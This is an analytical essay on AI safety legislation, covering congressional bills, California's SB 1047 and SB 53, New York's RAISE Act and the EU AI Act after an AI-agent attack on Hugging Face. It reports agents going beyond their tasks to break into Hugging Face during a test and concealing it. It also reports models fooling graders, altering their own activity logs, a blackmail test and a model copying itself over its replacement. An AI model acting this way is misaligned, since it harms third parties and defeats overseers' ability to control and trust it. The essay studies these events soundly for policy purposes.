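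| Senate kill-switch bill | Kennedy (R) | AI must have a kill switch that the companies control | None reported | Kennedy planned to seek passage without a vote |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Permanent ban, with federal efforts to prevent superintelligence worldwide | None reported | Announced on September 3 without its full text |
| Senate Commerce talks | Cruz (R), Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Developers must design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government can block unsafe models | Yes | Unpublished draft |

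The proposals differ most in who may stop a model and when. Kennedy would leave shutdowns to the company. Lieu and Moran would also let a government department order a shutdown. The Senate negotiators considered letting the government block a model before its release and letting the company challenge that decision in federal court.

A power to block public releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were taking part in an internal test. A kill switch would have helped only once somebody noticed the attack, and OpenAI took days to find out. Testing the agents beforehand might not have caught the problem either, since they reportedly had reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations. Of the six proposals, Hawley and Blumenthal's is perhaps the best suited to finding out why such scores mislead, because it would set up a standing programme for testing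 advanced AI. The programme would give the government information, but it is less clear who would have to act on it.

Kennedy planned to ask the Senate on September 16 to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. He told Everett and Gold that he didn't know whether anyone would object. He chose a modest bill because he thought a larger one "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them as well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found little optimism among senators about the Kennedy, Hawley or Sanders bills.

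### Why the leaders held back

President Trump was the most dismissive. In a September 14 post, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the investigations and impeachments of his earlier years in office. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He said that China had just announced it would do nothing to stand in AI's way, and that AI and data centres would become the greatest engine of economic development in history. He also wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

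One possible answer to Trump's question about industry leaders is that they believe what they say. Another is that they are advertising. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's statement, made weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". The advertising theory has some appeal because a product powerful enough to end the world also sounds powerful enough to earn a lot of money. It explains Hubinger better than Coxon, who had quit and was accusing the whole industry of recklessness. It also conflicts with Trump's own claim that the rules would ruin the companies asking for them. Whatever a company's motives are, they don't affect whether its rival's agents broke into Hugging Face.

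House Speaker Mike Johnson made a more conventional case. He thought the talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated, and he said a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. He also said the companies could "self-police" and slow down if they wanted to.

The last step is the weakest. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to competitors that don't, so each may prefer a general slowdown but be unwilling to start one. If companies agree among themselves to hold back, they risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. That may be why some senators tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Congress had passed its act on global catastrophic risk through the same annual bill in 2022. An exemption would have made Johnson's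 self-regulation more plausible, though agreements between rivals would still have had no government oversight.

A harder objection is that if American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, the world may get the same dangerous systems from a different country. Amodei accepted part of this. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that he could support a pause if it was verifiable and "truly global", which he thought unlikely. Failing that, he wanted democracies to control the pace of development under strong regulation while using chip export controls and better laboratory security to slow China down. So Amodei and Johnson disagree partly about how large the American lead is and whether export controls can protect it.

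Not all Republicans agreed with the president. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to start a kind of Manhattan Project on self-regulation, after which Congress could turn some of the rules into law. On the same day as Johnson's press conference, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon appeared with Sanders and Trahan at a Washington event called the Pro-Human AI Assembly. But Roll Call reported that Republican senators had barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that day.

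Preemption of state laws divided people who otherwise wanted a federal law. One national rule is simpler for companies than a different one in each state, but Congress could replace strict state laws with a weak federal one and then do nothing further. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Some safety advocates and House Democrats disliked the Obernolte–Trahan bill because it included preemption, even though Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing about AI.

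Congress also had little time. Commerce Committee chair Cruz had cancelled a markup before the August recess to focus on child safety. The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the election. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the break until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but he had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before leaving.

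The Senate talks lasted a little longer. Cruz had written that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, a narrower concern than loss of control. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, and the main dispute became who would run the tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Gold had reported 19 days earlier that a bill might be only a week away. Cruz said that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between an election and the start of the next Congress.

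### What Daniel Kokotajlo told the Senate

On the day news outlets reported that those talks had stalled, the White House acted without Congress. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", under a heading about ushering in "super intelligence". The administration had thus adopted the name of the technology Sanders wanted to ban. An accord with the industry accompanied the order. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

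Daniel Kokotajlo testified the next day, September 30, before a Senate subcommittee on disaster management that Hawley chaired. Kokotajlo used to forecast the future of AI at OpenAI and resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He now leads a small research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the text of his five-minute statement.

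His main claim was that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He said that AI already writes almost all the code at such companies, and that they are starting to train it to do the rest of the research. He guessed that the companies had about a 50 percent chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. The group that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand agents, and he expected an automated laboratory to have groups hundreds of times larger. People would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, dependent on explanations the AI wrote.

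He then argued that misbehaviour will become harder to notice:

- AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test shows less about what they will do elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to follow a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and this is becoming less reliable.
- The systems are becoming better than people at hacking, and some have already tried to fool graders and alter the records of their own activity.

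The Hugging Face attack supported much of this. Kokotajlo said that the agents knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks and did so anyway, despite some alignment training and acceptable-looking test scores. This is strong evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them and conceal it. It is weaker evidence for his prediction that tests will soon provide "almost no evidence" about behaviour in new situations, because one serious failure does not show how often tests fail. The 50 percent figure is, as he said, a personal forecast, and the attack provides little evidence about whether research automation will arrive in 2028 or ten years later.

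One of Kokotajlo's two requests was for far more openness from the AI industry. OpenAI had let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on site. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

He also asked the government to move computing power away from automating AI research. He said that, by recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. If that share dropped to 10 percent, they could use the rest for safety work and for serving customers. This would initially cut research computing to a fifth of its current level. But if a company's total computing power doubled every year, its research computing would return to the current level in about two years and four months, even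 at a 10 percent share. A longer delay would need a limit that does not grow with the company's total computing power.

Kokotajlo also addressed the suspicion that safety talk is a business strategy. He said Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but had not meaningfully done so. If they did, outsiders could confirm it because progress towards automating research would visibly slow. This test is better than guessing whether anyone is sincere, but it depends on his first request, since outsiders cannot see that progress without the companies' data.

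Kokotajlo's testimony came too late to affect anything before the election. The Senate was in its last week, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before November was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. The bills in the table were already public or in draft, so the testimony cannot have prompted them.

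### The New York City Council

On October 5 Coxon and Kokotajlo testified to the New York City Council, in its first hearing of all 51 members since 2022 (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). Coxon came voluntarily. The council, which rarely issues subpoenas, had subpoenaed Kokotajlo and a former Google DeepMind researcher who had left over a Pentagon contract.

Coxon told the council that on the current path humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI and that this could end in extinction, a stronger claim than the one in the resignation post. The former DeepMind researcher put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was.

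Some of the testimony was easier to check. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". The former DeepMind researcher described sending 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures to the laboratory's head, who passed them to two policy executives. Google signed the Pentagon contract before the executives had finished reviewing them. Lawmakers can address unchecked code or a company's procedure for hearing objections without having an opinion about extinction.

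The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had called the hearing to consider a package of AI bills. In New York, as in Washington, the bills existed before the witnesses testified. The hearing therefore did not prompt them, though it could still have improved their text or won over doubtful members.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. The bills that followed were considerably stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under discussion by December 4. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

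Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Altman asked the Senate for something close to this in 2023 and called it "disastrous" in 2025. Both bills depend on independent organisations to verify the companies' claims.

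The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use, so it would have applied to systems like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could limit the inputs used to develop a company's models or how fast those models gain abilities, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that the centre could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

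That resembles Kokotajlo's second request, and the draft appeared two months after he made it. But the wording is only weak evidence of a link, because "pacing" was already a slogan among company heads when he testified, as he pointed out himself. Staff could have taken the idea from him, from Amodei or from any of several think tanks.

The draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress enacted the bill in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028. Kokotajlo gave even odds of automated AI research by that date.

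None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The election is a likely reason, since Democrats who expect to run the committees in January have less need to trade preemption for Republican support. The lack of preemption may be why Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking. Democrats will still be at least four votes short of ending a filibuster in the Senate, and they will need the signature of a president who has called the danger a hoax.

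Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. A caucus is an informal group that cannot approve bills, so its launch counts as attention and public statements. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wanted a joint committee of both chambers, which would have more authority. Her model was the committee Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology.

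Congress had not passed an AI safety law by December 4. Much of its attention to AI that week went to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Members of both parties questioned him about the diversion of his company's chips to China.

Meanwhile, the executive branch had gone further than its rhetoric suggested. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also describe the administration's existing practice as, in effect, approval before release. On the ladder of uptake, these measures are nearer to enforcement than anything Congress had done.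 But they do not rest on a new law, and this administration or the next could drop them without asking Congress.

### The incident, the insiders or the voters

The attack is the event most likely to have produced legislation. The House kill-switch bill appeared the same month, about seven weeks before Coxon resigned, and Sanders, Hawley and Blumenthal all cited the attack in explaining why Congress should act. The insiders seem to have mainly influenced how quickly members acted after the resignation. In about a week, members revived older bills, wrote to their leaders and gave the Senate negotiators a reason to hurry. Coxon and Hubinger had offered a warning and a number, and hardly any of the specific duties in the September bills came from them.

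Nobody knows how lawmakers would have reacted to the resignation without the attack, so the effects of the two can't be completely separated. The 2023 hearings are a rough comparison, because well-known scientists gave similar warnings before any comparable incident had happened. Senators proposed licensing but passed nothing. But AI was also much weaker and less widely used in 2023, so the attack is only one of several differences.

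The public favoured regulation in general terms. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll by their own publication, *Transformer*, in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. A senator could cite the 91 percent figure to support nearly any bill in the table, from Kennedy's company-controlled switch to Blumenthal's federal tests.

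Observers disagree about how much AI mattered in the election. Sanders said it had become a major campaign issue all over the country. Smith (2026) says in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that it was rarely the headline issue. According to Axios, Americans had been turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before most of them heard about extinction risk. Consistent with this, the one measure with a plausible chance before the election was about electricity costs, which voters could see on their bills.

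Some of the interest in Congress also predated the attack and the resignation. Moran asked about AI that conducts its own research at the China hearing in June 2025. A year later he was a sponsor of the kill-switch bill, and by December he had helped to found the safety caucus. The 2025 hearing may have influenced him, or he may have asked the question because he was already worried.

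## Where catastrophic risk wording has become law

California, New York and the European Union have passed AI safety laws, but Congress has not. Enacted wording is the strongest evidence that a warning influenced policy, because legislators have to agree on it and opponents can try to remove it. Between 2024 and 2025, California's legislative text became more explicit about the danger of losing control of AI but dropped most of the duties meant to prevent it.

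### SB 1047 and the veto

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 for a hearing on June 18, 2024. Their analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, which warned that a loss of control over AI could end in human extinction. The staff repeated the letter's phrase about human extinction when they endorsed the bill. They also acknowledged that the bill was aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

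The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, about ten times the computing power used for any model then available. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check compliance. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify their customers.

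The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. A large union and several AI safety organisations supported them, but no leading AI developer was listed as a supporter. Nineteen organisations registered outright opposition, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology lobby TechNet. The Chamber argued that the state should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and that the bill would make developers liable for misuse they could not foresee.

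The draft exempted developers who could show, before training a model, that it was harmless. The Chamber objected that there was nothing to test at that stage. In response, the committee quoted the objection and removed the exemption. This left every developer of a covered model with the full set of duties, which the Chamber probably didn't want.

The bill passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 41 to 9. By then it required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, according to Fortune (2024). Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that misreadings of the bill had influenced its final amendments.

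Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he had three main objections to the bill. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could create a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and that it did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

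Two of those objections apply equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It uses the same computing threshold, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, and applies regardless of where anyone uses a model. Those two objections are therefore very unlikely to have been decisive. The remaining explanations are the request for evidence and, perhaps, an unstated objection to how much SB 1047 required.

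### The expert report and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said he would work with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other experts on an "empirical, science-based" analysis, Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. Li had criticised the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. She led the resulting working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley.

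Their report, published in June 2025, advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what older technologies such as search engines already pose. It recommended public information about safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. The report compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which had known smoking was harmful and concealed it. It also warned that capable AI systems might learn to deceive their overseers, a danger that can arise before a company releases them.

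Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the report, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the two California definitions with the one in the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | EU AI Act (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Size of harm | "Mass casualties", with no number, or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No number; significant effects on the EU market, health, safety, fundamental rights or society |
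| Routes to harm | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by a model acting alone; comparable harms | Expert-level help with the same weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control | Any risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can spread widely |
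| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25 operations; regulators can use other criteria |

Under SB 53, a "catastrophe" can be as small as 51 casualties, about the scale of a serious train crash. Congress's 2022 act on global catastrophic risk had set the threshold at damage to human civilisation. California's threshold makes the law easier to apply because a court can count casualties. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

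SB 53 lists evading control as a separate route to catastrophe. SB 1047 did not, though it covered autonomous crimes. The full text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also mentions loss of control in its opening findings, alongside hacking and biological attacks, but does not contain the word "extinction".

Those findings contain the most explicit link between hearings and legislation on catastrophic AI risk. The legislature declared that the governor's report and "testimony from legislative hearings" reflect advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risk, "which this act aims to address". This is only modest evidence that the hearings influenced the law, because the legislature named no witness there and legislators like to show that they consulted people. However, the statement is part of the enacted text, and Congress has produced nothing similar.

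The duties changed much more than the definitions:

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes, before training | Yes; large developers must publish it and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
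| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Yes | No |
| Customer checks at computing clusters | Yes | No |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, a first penalty could have reached $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, since large developers under the law have revenues above $500 million.

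SB 53 mostly requires large developers to follow their own plans for handling catastrophic risks. A plan must explain how the developer identifies these risks, what it does about them and when it brings in outsiders, but the state doesn't set a standard for any of this. The developer can weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. This duty directly addresses the warnings about loss of control. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot tell how candid they are.

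### Why Newsom signed the second bill

The legislature had already passed SB 1047 comfortably, so SB 53 became law because the governor's decision changed, not because lawmakers were newly convinced of catastrophic risk.

The best-supported explanation is that the bill imposed weaker duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists more than a dozen late changes made "to address opposition concerns". Wiener's side dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet then opposed the bill only if it was not amended further, although they still objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

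The expert report gave Newsom a reason to sign a bill similar to the one he had vetoed. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report gave Wiener the "green light". The report cannot be the whole explanation, because the bill departed from it on two important points. The working group favoured independent evaluation and cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, but the audits were dropped and the revenue threshold went up. The industry mostly prevailed where the experts wanted more than it would accept.

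Anthropic supported SB 53, which allowed Wiener to cite a frontier developer's backing. In its letter, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and said that it and many competitors already did most of what the bill required. Its support was therefore partly a result of the weaker duties. Anthropic still had a reason to want a law, since a company that publishes its safety tests is at a disadvantage if rivals can quietly stop publishing theirs.

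No AI disaster occurred between the veto and the signature, but the committee's evidence improved. In 2024 staff relied heavily on open letters from experts. A year later they could cite experiments, including the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test and another in which a model due for replacement copied itself over its successor. The 2025 analysis also cites *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in a footnote, more than a year before Kokotajlo testified to the US Senate. The same analysis described loss of control as one of the "less-established" risks. Better evidence may have helped keep the subject on the legislature's agenda, but the bill that the analysis accompanied required less than SB 1047 had.

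### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required safety plans, protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, and gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that legislators change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. She and the sponsor,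 Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised. Andrews, reporting for the privacy association IAPP, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that they adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and lowered the penalties. New York kept some requirements of its own, including ones on incidents, company ownership and oversight, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules, a power that California's legislators removed from SB 53. The law does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Judging the influence of the warnings by the bill that New York's legislature originally passed would overestimate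 it.

The EU's approach is broader and stricter. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Other criteria include having at least 10,000 registered business users, according to the working group's description, which the California committee quotes. A scientific panel can also alert regulators to a model that doesn't meet the numerical criteria.

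Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and companies can sign to help show that they comply, singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Under the act's timetable, the Commission could fine providers from August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The phrase "loss of control" therefore carries much greater legal risk for companies under EU law than under Californian law.

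### What happened when agents did escape

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. That July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, but OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack.

Under the law, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A realised catastrophic risk also counts, but the attack came nowhere near the threshold of 50 casualties, and there is no sign that it caused $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents were in a cybersecurity test, and lawyers could dispute whether their behaviour fits this category.

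An earlier draft of SB 53 covered more incidents, but the concessions of September 2025 included a requirement of actual harm for some kinds of incident. Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, a model acting without a user's request could have counted as an incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The attack would have met that definition much more easily.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used laws older than SB 53 when he sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about harm to rights that a community shares. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to stop the practices. SB 53 allows much larger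 penalties per violation but does not provide for such orders, which may be one reason he chose the older laws.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A reporting law should close this kind of gap, but Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state's first public summary of reported incidents is not due until 2027, so it is hard to tell how much companies have told the Office of Emergency Services.

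The federal government has so far not stopped either state. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a light national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The government does not appear to have sued over SB 53 since then, and Congress has not passed any of the preemption proposals.

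California has since restored some of the outside checks it gave up. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Newsom signed two more bills in the weeks before the midterms. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and is meant to keep unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. Neither includes the shutdown requirement from SB 1047. The attack may have made the bills easier to sign, but outside checks had already appeared in SB 1047, the expert report and the early drafts of SB 53.

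### Did legislators act on a weak argument?

A sceptic can object that these laws address dangers nobody has shown to be real. The philosopher David Thorstad has made a careful case against one of the main arguments for expecting AI catastrophe, that advanced AI will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to predict catastrophe. Money would help him, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that one must also show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about everything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

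The usual evidence for this is that AI systems learn the wrong goals. One system meant to keep tomatoes watered learned to put a bucket over its head so it could not see the dry ones. Thorstad answers that such examples involve very simple systems and small errors, and that modern language models understand moral instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

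The Hugging Face attack counts against that last step. A model can explain in conversation why an action is wrong and still take it while working on a task. OpenAI's agents were far more capable than the tomato system, and Kokotajlo told the Senate that they knew they were exceeding their assignment. But the attack does not refute Thorstad's main point. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. Breaking into a company to do well on a test is very different from wanting to rule the world, and we can't tell from the attack alone whether more capable systems would want to.

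California's SB 53 does not depend on the answer, because a model can help a terrorist make a virus without wanting anything, and a swarm of agents can do great damage while pursuing a trivial goal. Bonta's complaint is similarly practical. As quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), it dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

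Thorstad's argument matters more for stricter laws. Publishing a safety plan costs a large company little, so even a small chance of catastrophe could justify requiring one, and the published reports could help determine how large that chance is. A permanent ban on superintelligence would give up far more, so its supporters need a stronger argument that such systems would be uncontrollable.

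## Theories of why lawmakers hold hearings and whom they believe

A better argument about AI catastrophe helps only if lawmakers use hearings to judge arguments, and political scientists disagree about whether they do. Some think lawmakers hold hearings to learn, while others think they hold them to show voters where they stand. Followers of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas think hearings can sometimes be deliberation, in which the better argument changes minds.

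### Learning, display and deliberation

Keith Krehbiel's informational theory starts from the fact that legislators vote on policies without knowing what those policies will do. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) built a mathematical model in which a chamber leaves this problem to a committee. The committee can put in the effort to become expert. If it does, it learns exactly what each policy would do and then proposes a bill. Other members can see that the committee studied the subject, but not what it found.

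Relying on a committee's expertise works badly when the committee and the chamber want different things. The chamber suspects the committee of using its knowledge to get its own way, so it rewrites or rejects the bill. The committee expects this and may not bother to study the subject. Gilligan and Krehbiel showed that the chamber often does better by agreeing in advance not to amend the committee's bill, provided that their preferences aren't too far apart and expertise isn't too hard to acquire. In *Information and Legislative Organization*, Krehbiel set this theory against the common view that Congress's organisation mainly helps members trade favours.

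If the informational theory is right, warnings of AI catastrophe should influence members most on questions they know least about, such as which models to test and how. A committee full of members known to fear AI would also struggle to persuade the rest of the chamber, however good its witnesses were.

Mayhew, in *Congress*, starts from members' need to win elections. Members advertise their names, claim credit for benefits such as dams, and take positions by publicly stating judgements that voters or interest groups may care about. A member taking a position is "a speaker rather than a doer". Mayhew also remarked that politicians "often get rewarded for taking positions rather than achieving effects" (quoted in Highton and Rocca, 2005, *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*).

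It is hard for legislators to claim credit for preventing a catastrophe. Mayhew noted that a voter may believe a member who claims credit for a dam, but hardly anyone believes a member who claims to have curbed inflation. A member who helped prevent human extinction would have even less to show, so expressing concern may do more for a member's re-election than anything else they could do on the subject. On this account, members will repeat frightening lines from testimony in press releases and put less effort into binding duties. AI may be a partial exception, since LegBranch's *Evaluating Congress’s information processing capacity* lists science and technology among the few subjects on which "positional" hearings have become less common.

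Habermas asked what would make the outcome of an argument reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists four conditions that people must assume when they argue in earnest:

- Nobody with something relevant to contribute is left out.
- Everyone has an equal voice.
- People say what they honestly think.
- Nobody is under coercion.

Real discussions rarely meet all four conditions, but obvious violations are a reason to distrust the result. A congressional hearing violates the first two by design, because staff choose the witnesses and members control the speaking time. A British committee's open call for written evidence comes closer to meeting the first. If hearings allow deliberation, a warning should change how members understand the problem, several witnesses should build on one another's points, and members should sometimes give up a position they arrived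 with.

A single hearing can serve more than one of these purposes. In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You argue that committees use hearings both to gather information they need and to control what the public hears. One of their examples is about AI. In September 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal told witnesses that he could "go down our framework and tie the proposals to specific comments" by Sam Altman and others. The testimony may have shaped the proposals, but a senator can also match proposals to testimony after deciding on them, and can easily thank witnesses who didn't influence him.

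### Hearings as signals to people outside the room

*Information and Congressional Hearings* (Diermeier and Feddersen, 1998) presents a model in which a hearing can inform the full chamber even if the committee learns nothing from it and has extreme views, as long as the testimony contains some information and the hearing takes resources to hold. The model offers a way to reconcile the informational theory with the observation that committee members often seem unmoved by testimony.

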